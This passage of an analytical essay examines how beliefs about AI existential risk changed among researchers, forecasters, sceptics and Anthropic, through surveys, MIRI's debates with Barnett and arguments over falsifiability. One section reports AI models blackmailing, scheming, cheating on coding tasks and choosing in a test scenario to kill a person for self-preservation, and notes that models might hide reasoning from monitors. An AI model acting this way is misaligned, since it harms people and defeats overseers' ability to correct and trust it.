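| Refusal to name in advance what would change one's mind | Sometimes. The belief may rest on many small pieces of evidence, or the person may not be able to foresee the relevant discovery. | Requests for such a statement, the answers, and what people did when something they had named happened |

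## What the record of beliefs about AI risk shows

To check most of the signs in that table, we need dated records of what particular people believed and why. Few people who worry about AI have published such records, so much of the history comes from memory, and people who were there remember it differently.

### Who changed and who joined

Each of Ngo's three explanations of the shift in arguments implies a different pattern in individuals' beliefs and writing. If newcomers brought the new arguments, people who were in the field in 2014 should still believe roughly what they believed then. If the original proponents changed their minds, their credences should have moved. If only the emphasis changed, their writing should have changed while their beliefs stayed much the same.

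Ngo had four changes in mind. Researchers worried more about getting a system to pursue the intended goal at all. They worried less about self-improving machines and more about the effects of growing hardware. They took prosaic alignment more seriously, and they had criticized the idea that any advanced AI would pursue a long-term goal insatiably. Ngo would have been surprised if one explanation accounted for most of these changes.

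A field's average estimate of AI risk can change because people join or leave, even if nobody changes their mind. For example, if 20 people in a field give a 50% chance of catastrophe and 30 newcomers give 10%, the average falls from 50% to 26%.

Garfinkel and a colleague disagreed in 2020 about whether something like this had happened. A reader had asked whether effective altruists had deferred too much on AI risk or had simply failed to examine the arguments. Garfinkel answered that "something went wrong, epistemically", but he wasn't sure what. He remembered that a few years earlier, people concerned with the long-term future had thought AI was by far the most urgent problem and had expected AGI to arrive soon and suddenly. Some had wondered whether to encourage anyone to start a PhD in machine learning, since it might be too late by the time they finished. He was confident that over the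 previous three years people had, on average, come to see both a sudden leap and very early AGI as less likely.

Garfinkel doubted that new evidence could explain all of this. Christiano could have made his 2018 argument for a gradual takeoff as early as the mid-2000s, and machine learning had largely overtaken older approaches to AI by the time Bostrom's book came out. People had either been slow to reach the new views or made a more recent mistake in adopting them. That judgment is a little harsh, since people can overlook a good argument without reasoning badly, but it is harder to excuse them for neglecting arguments that critics such as Hanson had already published.

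He also suspected that people had often underestimated how uncertain and optimistic the field's prominent members were. If so, part of the apparent shift was only people correcting their impression of what those members believed.

The colleague said that Garfinkel's description mostly didn't match their experience. When they began talking to researchers in mid-2016, Christiano's approach was already a visible alternative to MIRI's. By the summer of 2017, staff at key organizations were saying that something else had replaced the Bostrom and Yudkowsky picture of AI risk. Christiano and AI Impacts published their criticisms of the sudden leap months later, so dating beliefs by when they were published may place a change too late.

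As far as the colleague could tell, most people who had a considered view in 2017 still held roughly the same one in 2020. One influential researcher who had expected AGI extremely soon came to expect it even sooner. The colleague thought the average view had moved because younger people with machine learning backgrounds had joined, and they tended to agree with Christiano more than with MIRI.

Rohin Shah, one of the younger researchers the colleague had named, corrected part of this account. He had started out in programming languages, Adam Gleave in distributed systems and Christiano in theoretical computer science. Shah suspected that they had all moved to machine learning because they disagreed with MIRI's approach and thought machine learning would achieve more. The colleague accepted this and withdrew the suggestion that these researchers preferred machine learning mainly for sociological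 reasons.

According to Shah, these newcomers had considered MIRI's approach and rejected it, which is some evidence against the approach. But they rejected a research method, and they went on to work on the same danger.

Neither account is conclusive. Garfinkel admitted that he was hazy about what he had believed, and Shah, whose experience was closer to Garfinkel's, suggested that part of the difference might be between the San Francisco Bay Area and Europe. They did agree that people had deferred too much. The colleague recalled people discussing how to interpret brief, cryptic remarks they had heard third-hand, and a period when people around them were troubled to hear that "people at OpenAI" expected AGI soon, without knowing which people or how soon. Members of a group like that can all change their views together even if few of them have weighed an argument.

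### Probabilities with dates on them

Published probabilities are stronger evidence than memories, but they seldom cover the same person for long. Carlsmith and Garfinkel are the clearest individual cases. Carlsmith more than doubled his estimate of 5% within about a year, while Garfinkel guessed that his credence in an existential accident had fallen about tenfold. Both continued to treat AI as a leading priority.

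AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at the main machine-learning conferences. It asked them how likely the long-run effect of human-level AI was to be "extremely bad", giving human extinction as an example. The median answer was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which the researchers collectively gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047.

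The risk question assumes that such AI arrives, so the answer didn't have to change with the date. Still, the median's staying at 5% is striking given how much the technology changed. Rises and falls may have canceled out, and 5% is a convenient round number for something unlikely but not negligible. These researchers as a group had never adopted the AI-first conclusion, so a wish to protect it probably doesn't explain their steady median. A steady number from people who do hold the conclusion isn't much evidence of such a wish either.

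Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked a more specialized group about its reasons in their 2021 *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. 75 researchers in AI safety and governance answered. They were asked to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been responsible. The scenarios included Bostrom's, both halves of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, war and misuse. The researchers judged no scenario clearly more likely than the others, disagreed widely, and mostly had little confidence in their answers.

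By 2021, people in the field did not agree on a single replacement for the classic argument. A single survey can't show how many of them had once relied on Bostrom's scenario, and nobody had asked the field the same question in 2014.

The Forecasting Research Institute has come closer to following people as they argue. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which 169 people exchanged arguments about threats to humanity over several months. Some were experts, and 89 were "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on earlier questions about world events. By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups' estimates had hardly moved closer during the discussion.

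The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply and asked them to find the sources of their disagreement. The worried group ended at about 20% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and the sceptical group at 0.12%, and again neither moved much towards the other. The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change their minds. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

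| Who | When | Estimate of the danger | Same people throughout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 2021 to 2022 | Rose from 5% to more than 10% | Yes |
| Garfinkel | About 18 months before his 80,000 Hours interview | Fell about tenfold, by his own guess | Yes, but from memory |
| AI researchers | 2016, 2022, 2023 | Median of 5% each time | No |
| Worried and sceptical forecasters | One project, published in 2024 | About 20% and 0.12%, with little movement | Yes |

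The lack of movement fits the colleague's description of disagreements that nobody could resolve. We would also expect it if each side already knew the other's arguments, since someone who has taken an argument into account shouldn't change their estimate on hearing it again. The sceptics changed their estimates as little as the worried participants did, so we can't use the lack of movement to decide which side, if either, was protecting a conclusion.

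Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Someone who estimated a low risk of catastrophe because they expected slow progress should now raise that estimate, but someone who expected progress to be fast and safe has no such reason to revise theirs.

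### Changes of course

Yudkowsky has changed his mind about what to do more sharply than most people in the field, as he pointed out in a discussion of Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), an essay that attacks his views. In 2001 he told his institute's main funder, who had been paying for an attempt to build advanced AI as fast as possible, that alignment might need work too. In the early 2020s he announced that technical work on alignment wouldn't be finished in time, and the institute mostly turned to warning the world.

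Both changes were hard to make in public, and the first went against what his supporter was funding. But he considered AI the most important thing in the world before and after each one. Another participant in the discussion claimed that MIRI's core views dated from about 2005 and had not changed in response to the success of deep learning. This claim overlooks the change in the 2020s, though that change was towards greater alarm.

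In an April 2024 entry in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread of his short posts, Matthew Barnett listed ideas that made him more optimistic about AI than he thought most effective altruists were, and less inclined to support heavy regulation. He later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work. He says he developed his main views on AI risk before he could profit much from them, and points to hundreds of comments and posts from 2023 onward.

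Barnett rejects the practical advice that goes with the AI-first conclusion, but he still sees some danger. In 2024 he put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at less than about 20%, if there was no global pause. Carlsmith's figure of more than 10% could lie in the same range. The two disagree about what people should do, which we couldn't have predicted from those numbers alone. One observer thought that over about two years Barnett's expectations of how AI would develop had changed less than his view of whether that development was good or bad.

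### What language models should have changed

Barnett's dispute with MIRI over language models' common sense is a more recent test of whether people revised their beliefs when they should have. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), he argued that MIRI's researchers should now think alignment is easier than they had believed.

Barnett's claim was only about finding something people could consult, which would take a description of an outcome and return a judgment about as good as an ordinary person's. MIRI called this problem "value identification". A machine that understood human values perfectly might still not solve it, because the machine could lie about them or stay silent. Barnett thought GPT-4 was probably on its way to an adequate solution, because it gave reasonable answers to moral questions and usually did what people intended. He didn't think this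 solved the separate problem of making a powerful AI care about the answers.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that at no point since 1996 had he thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what humans approve of. He thinks it is easy to get something into an AI's predictions but hard to get it into the AI's preferences. Barnett answered that his post had not claimed otherwise.

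Another commenter thought both sides agreed about superintelligence but disagreed about what comes before it. Yudkowsky had expected machines to grasp human concepts only once they were superintelligent, or very slightly earlier. If machines grasp those concepts years earlier, people have time to use that ability. Rob Bensinger of MIRI conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language so well so early, and said they had revised some of their views about AI. But he asked how exactly this helped anyone control a superintelligence.

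One suggestion was to use the language model as part of the AI's goal. The instruction "ask the model what's good" is very short, so the complexity of human values would no longer be an obstacle. Bensinger objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is a short instruction too, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others found the comparison unfair because a person on the telephone is slower than the AI and lacks the context, while a language model could be part of the AI and have access to all its information.

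Bensinger's main argument was that contact with the world corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its bad preferences. An AI with mistaken ideas about chemistry will fail at chemistry, and training will tend to remove the mistakes, but an AI that doesn't care about people can be as good at chemistry as one that does. A critic answered that training can correct behavior as well. If half of the training examples reward a model for treating people well, training penalizes the wrong behavior just as it penalizes a false belief. Bensinger replied that an AI with some unrelated goal could earn the same rewards by working out what its trainers want. The dispute was now about how training shapes motives, which better language comprehension alone can't settle.

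Yudkowsky eventually called the success of deep learning a "huge update against alignment success", because nobody can see what such systems are doing inside. He said it would be a small update in favor if language models ended up at the center of advanced AI.

He gave no numbers, but he counted one development as good news and another as bad. By conservation of expected evidence, if progress through opaque methods made him much less hopeful, progress through inspectable methods should have made him more hopeful. MIRI's earlier choice of research supports him. Bensinger pointed out that it had long worked on making AI understandable and not on language, which suggests that its researchers treated opacity as a danger before deep learning became dominant.

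### A smile, a broom and a sentence in English

We can check the old texts to see whether Barnett was right that MIRI had counted specifying values as a serious problem. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Magical Categories* is about a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard wanted to train simple machines to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then use what they had learned as the basic values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky predicted that such an AI would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard indignantly replied that a superintelligence would recognize expressions better than people do and would certainly not confuse them with molecular pictures.

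Yudkowsky answered that examples can't determine a concept by themselves. He told a story, which he warned might not be true, about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. It correctly classified every photograph they had held back from training, but did no better than chance when the army tested it. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognize the weather.

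He supported the point with a calculation. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65{,}536}$ possible pictures. Each way of sorting those pictures into smiles and non-smiles is a possible concept, so the number of concepts is

$$2^{\,2^{65{,}536}}$$

Any realistic set of examples can rule out at most a small fraction of the concepts a machine might learn. What the machine learns depends on which concepts it tends to favor, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect it to favor ours.

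He went on to say that a novice thinks the problem is forcing an AI to do what you want, but that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication". He saw the difficulty as conveying the boundaries of a category such as "good", which no training examples could fully mark out. This passage strongly supports Barnett. Present-day language models can distinguish a molecular smiley face from what Hibbard had in mind, so they favor human concepts more than the essay would lead us to expect.

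But in the next paragraph, Yudkowsky supposed that Hibbard had conveyed the concept of a smile exactly. The AI would seem to work while it was weak, because it could only get smiles by pleasing people. Once it was powerful enough, it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles. Hibbard had asked for the wrong thing, so communicating it better wouldn't have helped.

A defender can also point out that in Hibbard's design the machine's concept of a smile would be its goal. When Yudkowsky wrote about conveying a concept, he therefore meant getting it into the AI's goals as well as its knowledge. The essay doesn't separate the two problems, so it doesn't state either side's later position.

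MIRI's later writing, which Barnett quotes at length in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, distinguishes more clearly between specifying what people intend and building a system that pursues it, and treats both as hard. In its 2017 research agenda, MIRI warned that a system that can work out the intended goals must also be built to pursue them, a point Yudkowsky and Bensinger say they have always made. In the same passage, MIRI called writing out people's full intentions in machine-readable form "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks". It proposed that machines learn those intentions from data instead, which is roughly what language models went on to do.

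In a talk the same year, Nate Soares discussed the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic depiction of AI. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's instruction left out other things Mickey cared about.

In 2010 someone remarked to Yudkowsky that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and he praised the line. Barnett took this as some evidence that Yudkowsky expected language comprehension to come very late. Others looked up the context and found that the remark was about speed. It compared the step from understanding English to controlling the world with the few decades between computers' first legal game of chess and their defeat of grandmasters. On that reading, the prediction could still come true.

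A later reviewer of the dispute thought the whole community had changed its mind between 2007 and 2023 and should admit it. In 2007 people thought nobody could safely extract even approximate human values in a convenient form, because only a superintelligence could do it and it would kill them first. By 2023 a language model had done it. The reviewer was struck by how defensive the responses were, but also found it hard to recall changing their own mind in their twenties and thirties. People who forget their old beliefs can sincerely report that they always held their current ones.

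The texts show that MIRI treated specification as one of the hard problems, as Barnett says, but also that it always said an AI must care about the right values, as MIRI says. MIRI therefore had reason to become somewhat less concerned, but the change may have been too small to notice. Suppose someone gave a 90% chance that people would fail to make an AI care about the right values and, independently, a 50% chance that they would fail to specify them. The chance of at least one failure would be 95%. If language models then solved specification, it would fall to 90%. The chance of success would double from 5% to 10%, but the person would sound as pessimistic as before.

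### Can anything count against the theory?

Two years later, Barnett and his co-founders at Mechanize made a broader criticism of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares had just published. The book argues that current training methods produce AI systems with alien preferences, and that these systems will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett and his colleagues objected that the book supports this with parables and analogies and almost no experiments. They thought a theory that predicts how future superintelligences will behave, but nothing about the systems that come before them, is unfalsifiable in practice.

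As part of their evidence, Barnett and colleagues write that Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated neither language models nor how easy it would be to make them behave in a friendly way. They add that whenever new evidence seemed to challenge the pair's theory, the two insisted it had been compatible all along. Barnett and colleagues leave open whether the two reinterpreted their old claims or had made claims vague enough to fit anything.

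Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that this explains away friendly behavior, and they compare the chatbot to a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker could have many motives, including a plan to poison everyone, but we don't take that possibility seriously without some specific sign of it. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because we know a lot about why people bake for their colleagues and have no comparable experience with the motives of machines.

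Readers of the essay answered that logical arguments are evidence too, and that if there are good reasons to expect a dangerous behavior only in very capable systems, its absence from today's systems is only weak evidence against it. One reader added that when researchers do produce such a behavior in an experiment, people dismiss it as artificial. The dialogue *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology* mocks the charge of unfalsifiability by giving it to the spokesperson of a company called Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated, who promises investors full repayment within two years. His opponent thinks the company is a fraud but can't say when it will collapse, so the spokesperson calls the opponent's theory unscientific.

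In earlier arguments about MIRI, one defender replied that falsifiability is symmetric, because we can only test a theory against a rival that predicts something different. If a dog is in a burning room, someone who predicts that the fire will kill it also predicts that the room will get hotter. The heat counts against a rival who expected the fire to go out, but not against one who expected it to grow and leave the dog unharmed. Until the end, the theory that the dog will die and the theory that it will survive the growing fire are equally hard to refute. Similarly, the people who warned about AI have been tested against those who doubted that powerful general systems would come at all, but not against optimists who expected the same systems and thought they would be safe.

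A critic offered the Second Coming as a counterexample. If Jesus returns tomorrow, that refutes the theory that he never will, but if he doesn't, that refutes neither this theory nor the theory that he will return someday. The defender answered that anyone who believes in a return must give some chance to its happening tomorrow, so every day without one is slight evidence against that belief.

Barnett's side had a better objection, that someone who understands intelligence well enough to be nearly certain of disaster, as they claim to, should also be able to predict other things along the way. An astronomer who knows that an asteroid will hit the Earth can tell us where to look for it beforehand. Defenders replied that the end of a process can be easier to predict than the middle, just as we can be sure that a strong chess program will beat us without being able to name its moves. Barnett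 thought they were assuming what they needed to show, that AI will be a single opponent trying to win a contest against humanity.

The defender's logic is right, but it doesn't justify being nearly certain either way. If two theories have made the same predictions so far, the evidence hasn't favored either of them. A very high or very low credence must then rest on something else, such as the theoretical arguments the two sides were already disputing.

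The theories may not have predicted the same things, either. An observation that fits a theory can still count against it if the rival theory made that observation more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives the pessimistic theory 90%, and that under the optimistic theory there was a 95% chance that today's chatbots would behave in a friendly way. If friendly behavior was 80% likely under the pessimistic theory, because training would produce it whatever the motives underneath, the person's credence in that theory should fall to about 88%. If it was only 30% likely, their credence should fall to 74%. The size of the drop depends on how likely Yudkowsky and Soares would have said friendly chatbots were before anyone had built one.

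### Evidence that bears the other way

The evidence from recent years includes AI models behaving badly as well as friendly chatbots. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behavior in an online supplement to their book. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed and schemed, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks. In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed, models from several companies chose to kill a person to preserve themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares thought we would expect such cases if AI systems have alien drives.

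Barnett and colleagues replied that humans do all of this too. People blackmail, cheat and flatter, so a system that learned from human writing might be expected to do the same. They added that the behavior is rare, and that companies have made successive models more controllable by finding and fixing problems.

Both sides can therefore fit the same list into their theories. It would help if Yudkowsky and Soares had described beforehand what behavior would look human rather than alien, and if Barnett and colleagues had described what would look alien. The cases are still evidence against the view that ordinary training would remove such behavior altogether.

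Some readers thought it didn't matter whether the drives were alien. One argued in the comments on Barnett and colleagues that a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too, so an AI only needs preferences that differ from ours to be dangerous. Another replied that this was no longer Yudkowsky and Soares's argument and that people should judge it separately. The first reader thought Bostrom had already made this broader argument in 2014.

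This is a small, observable example of a replacement argument. The reader's defense is good if they relied on Bostrom's version from the start. But anyone who became more worried because the book persuaded them that AI systems have alien drives should become less worried if they now think the drives are human, even if they still find the broader argument convincing.

Some evidence should also make some optimists more worried. When Bensinger asked in 2023 how good language skills could help with alignment, a commenter on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* suggested making AI systems think out loud in ordinary text, so that people could read their reasoning. Developers later built systems that reason in writing, and researchers found that reading this reasoning can help them catch misbehavior. But in 2025 Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues warned in *Chain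 of Thought Monitorability* that this opportunity is fragile, because later systems might do more of their reasoning without writing it down, or learn to write reasoning that looks harmless. Anyone who became less worried because they could read a model's reasoning should worry more again as that reasoning gets harder to read or trust.

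## Whether sceptics and AI companies pass the same test

Many people used to be calm about AI because they thought human-level systems were far off. In *“Long” timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recalls that some people wanted to prepare because the technology might arrive within a couple of decades, while others thought it wouldn't and that preparing was a waste of time. She thinks both positions made sense. But as AI advanced, people who had relied on human-level systems being far off had to worry more or find another reason not to.

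### Sceptics and their new reasons

The AI researcher Oren Etzioni wrote in 2016 that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat, citing a survey about when AI researchers expected it to arrive. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply in MIT Technology Review, said he was "not even addressing" the account of the danger that had made Bostrom's book influential.

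In 2020 Etzioni offered a different reassurance, that we would see human-level AI coming. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a reader's summary, lists the warning signs he proposed, which he compared to canaries in a coal mine. They included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test such as Winograd schemas, sentences where it takes common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. After one of these signs appeared, he expected "ample time" to design off-switches before human-level AI arrived.

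This does well on one of the questions we have been asking people who worry about AI, because he said in advance what should change people's minds. The new reason was also close to the old one, since both assume that human-level AI isn't near. Some items on the list have since come true. Language models now handle Winograd schemas about as well as people do, and driverless taxis carry paying passengers. The important question is whether people who accepted the list became more worried as this happened.

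People can explain away a dead canary. A commenter on *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence…"* was struck by how fast programs had improved on Winograd schemas, from 63% to 71%, with humans at about 92%. But the commenter thought that matching human accuracy on them would be much less impressive than passing a Turing test run by an expert, because developers can aim at a test as narrow as Winograd schemas. The reader who summarized Etzioni's article suggested that by the time self-driving cars and AI doctors were in practical use, people would already have solved limited versions of AI safety. Both points are reasonable, and both were made before the results were known. Someone who thinks of them only afterwards is in the same position as someone who finds a replacement argument just in time to keep their conclusion.

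Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, had also thought human-level AI was far off. "I thought it was 30 to 50 years or even longer away," he said in 2023, as quoted in the encyclopedia article *Existential risk from AI*. He no longer thought so, and he became one of the best-known people warning about AI. His conclusion changed along with his reason, as it should under belief propagation, though this doesn't show whether his new level of worry was right.

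Suppose a sceptic once gave a 5% chance of human-level AI within 25 years and a 10% chance that it would cause a catastrophe if it came, for an overall risk of 0.5%. If they now give a 60% chance of its arriving in that time, the overall risk should rise to 6%. It would be suspicious if their estimate hadn't risen, just as it was suspicious when worried people's estimates didn't dip. To stay at 0.5%, the sceptic would need to have cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to about 0.8%, and we could ask what they learned that made AI look twelve times safer.

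But predicting how capable AI will be is different from predicting how dangerous it will be, and many sceptics never relied on AI being far off. In 2015 the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that "AI dystopias project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence." He meant that a very intelligent machine needn't want to dominate anyone. Faster progress doesn't contradict this, so it gave Pinker no reason to worry more. Etzioni's critics relied on the same distinction when they said his survey about timing missed the point. Their objection to using long timelines against Bostrom also applies to using short timelines to support him. But this defense only works for people who already had a reason like Pinker's when they were predicting slow progress.

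### From snake oil to normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the book *AI Snake Oil* in 2024. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected the view of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, noted that calling AI normal is, at least rhetorically, a very different claim from calling it snake oil.

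Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, described the change as a shift in focus from AI's present effects to its medium-term future. That is plausible, because a company can sell a worthless AI product today even if the technology later transforms the economy. Their main thesis is that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it, so institutions have many chances to shape what happens. They cited a 2021 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, whose predictions about the technology were "eerily accurate" but whose predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong about the direction of change. If accuracy about one implies so little about the other, someone can be wrong about how fast AI will improve and still be right about how slowly society will change.

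Narayanan and Kapoor also refused some support they could have used. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, some readers moved towards their view, and they told those readers that they might not have understood the thesis. Since they don't count a weak model as evidence for the thesis, it is fair for them not to count a strong one as evidence against it. But this makes the thesis hard to test by watching AI improve. They called it "a very weak claim" and said that many readers found it almost tautological. Like the general core of the case for worry, it is compatible with almost any news about capabilities, so it can't be used to estimate how large the risk is.

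The two may have become slightly less confident in their thesis. In September 2025 they wrote that it would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, from July 2026, Narayanan (2026) said the framework was correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as a possible cause. He was not very worried about this and denied that any milestone in a lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. He may only have been stating more clearly what they had always assumed, since they had already rejected a fast takeoff. Either way, he named in advance a condition under which the framework would no longer hold. That condition is close to the discontinuity assumption, which many people worried about AI risk had stopped relying on by then.

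In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a non-profit to study what slows AI's effects on society. They called advanced AI transformative but still expected people and organizations to set the pace. Narayanan and Kapoor had called the original essay the most influential thing either had done, and they were expanding it into a book. Their careers are now tied to a thesis, much as alignment researchers' are. To their credit, the new organization also plans to study the prospects for recursive self-improvement, and that work could show that the thesis no longer holds.

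### Who would lose by changing their mind

Readers of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argued about financial motives as well as evidence. Barnett and his co-founders at Mechanize work on automating labor, so they stand to gain if people worry less about AI. One commenter thought the financial motive was arguably even stronger at MIRI, because Yudkowsky and Soares's expertise "isn't really transferable to anything else" and they would have no other career to turn to if they decided that AI was safe.

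Another commenter called this nonsense, arguing that either man's understanding of AI would be worth more than a million dollars a year to an employer, and that their endorsement would be worth billions to a company racing to build AGI. Others rejected those figures. One doubted that Yudkowsky could do the job of an entry-level researcher at an AI company. Another calculated that the endorsement would be worth about $440 million if it made a tenth of the staff at Meta's superintelligence lab 10% more effective for ten years. The same person was willing to bet $10,000 that Anthropic wouldn't pay $3 billion for it, but the two sides couldn't agree on how to settle the bet, partly because an endorsement loses most of its value once people know it was paid for.

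Even an agreed price wouldn't have revealed anyone's motive. People who think AI is safe are more likely to start AI companies, and people who think it will kill everyone are more likely to make a career of warning about it, so in both cases the career may come from the belief. Barnett's claim that his views came first is easier to check than most, because he can point to posts from 2023. But Oliver could make the same claim about his views on the opera. Lewis thought many claims of this kind, perhaps most, are mistaken, and that it is hard to tell which.

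Lewis also pointed out that it is easy to return a charge of bias. If Eleanor tells Oliver that his involvement with opera has biased him, he can answer that her narrow idea of what is good has biased her. Readers of the Mechanize essay did much the same. A moderator eventually suggested going back to the arguments, but one participant objected that motives were too important to leave out, because money and power had probably shaped the development of AI more than reasoning had.

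Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, who are faculty and students at Boston University, wrote in 2026 that AI executives have probably come to believe their own hype. But they also wrote that writers, artists and professors have a motive to accept weak arguments against a technology that threatens their work. They quote the psychologist Paul Bloom, who compared asking academics about ChatGPT to asking taxi drivers about Uber.

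Their best evidence is the timing of critics' objections. Data centers had existed for decades, but concern about their environmental effects rose sharply only after AI had become unpopular for other reasons. By the group's figures, a year of heavy chatbot use produces about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, while the average American is responsible for about 14 tonnes. People who had long defended remixing and file-sharing began to favor strict copyright once AI companies were doing the copying.

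These could have the same innocent explanations, even though they look like replacement arguments to justify a dislike of AI. The group says the environmental toll could double or triple within five years, which is a good reason to become concerned now. An artist may think that copying by a company worth billions differs from copying by a teenager. Kumar and colleagues accept that professors and artists may see real damage sooner because they are close to it, and they spend most of their essay on the arguments themselves.

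### Building dangerous systems in order to make them safe

A reader of Lewis's essay later suggested another example for his list, the claim that building enormous language models is both good for making AI more capable and the best way to make it safe.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has defended a version of this claim since its early days. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that a major reason the company exists is to do safety research on "frontier" systems, the most advanced ones available. It gives several arguments:

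- Many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models.
- Researchers need to see how safety methods behave as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, people will need convincing evidence, and only large models can provide it.

The company admitted that safety research could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. It also said its expectation of rapid progress might be wrong, adding, "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development".

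These are good reasons for safety researchers to have access to advanced models, but they don't show that the researchers' employer should build and sell those models or be ahead of everyone else. Anthropic acted on this distinction at first, when it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it.

Lewis's suspicion applies most clearly to how the company handled its own uncertainty. The company described three possible worlds and explained why its work would be valuable in each. If making AI safe is easy, it would speed up AI's benefits. If safety is hard but possible, it would find ways to train systems safely, and if safety is practically impossible, it would gather the evidence and warn people. It would be surprising if one strategy were the best in all three worlds, even if it were good in each. A critic objected that scaling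 models up quickly is fine if safety is easy but very risky if it is nearly impossible, and wanted to know how likely the company thought each world was.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company doesn't change the risk if safety is easy, lowers it by two percentage points if safety is hard, and raises it by five if safety is practically impossible. The company then reduces the overall risk only if safety is more than two and a half times as likely to be hard as to be practically impossible. The general reasons for studying frontier models can't show whether this is true.

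By 2026 the emphasis had moved to influence on rivals, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explained the company's strategy mainly in these terms. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He acknowledges a "real tension", because this works better for the leading company, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

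Amodei says this reason led to the company's founding, so by his account it was already held. But an argument from influence suits a market leader better than the 2023 argument from research, because influence grows with the lead, while research needs only access to advanced models. In September 2026, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The sale in November raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Amodei answers that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Such sacrifices are better evidence than statements, if outsiders can check how much the company gave up.

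Karpf was responding to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for slowing the rate at which AI becomes more capable. Self-interest could explain that call, since a leading company may favour a rule that stops others from catching up. But if racing ahead and asking everyone to slow down both count as proof of greed, the accusation has the same fault as the witch trials. A fairer test would be how much a proposed rule would restrict Anthropic itself.

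On November 18, 2026, the day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic is racing to be first to build self-improving AI, although the company warns that people could lose control of such AI or that it could put too much power in a few hands. They accuse Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center also accuses Anthropic of presenting self-improvement to investors as a core advantage and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

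The charge about pledges is the easiest to check. In 2023 Anthropic said it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability level only if it could meet safety standards. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The reason it gave was that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the result could be "a world that is less safe". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this reason in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and calls it an excuse.

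The reason is a fair one, but Anthropic could have thought of it in 2023, when it was already worried about competitive races. It is also hard to reconcile with the Race to the Top. If responsible practices lead rivals to follow, rivals should have copied a promise to pause. If they didn't, we would expect Anthropic to have become less confident in its influence, but Amodei wrote in November that its record "validates the overall strategy".

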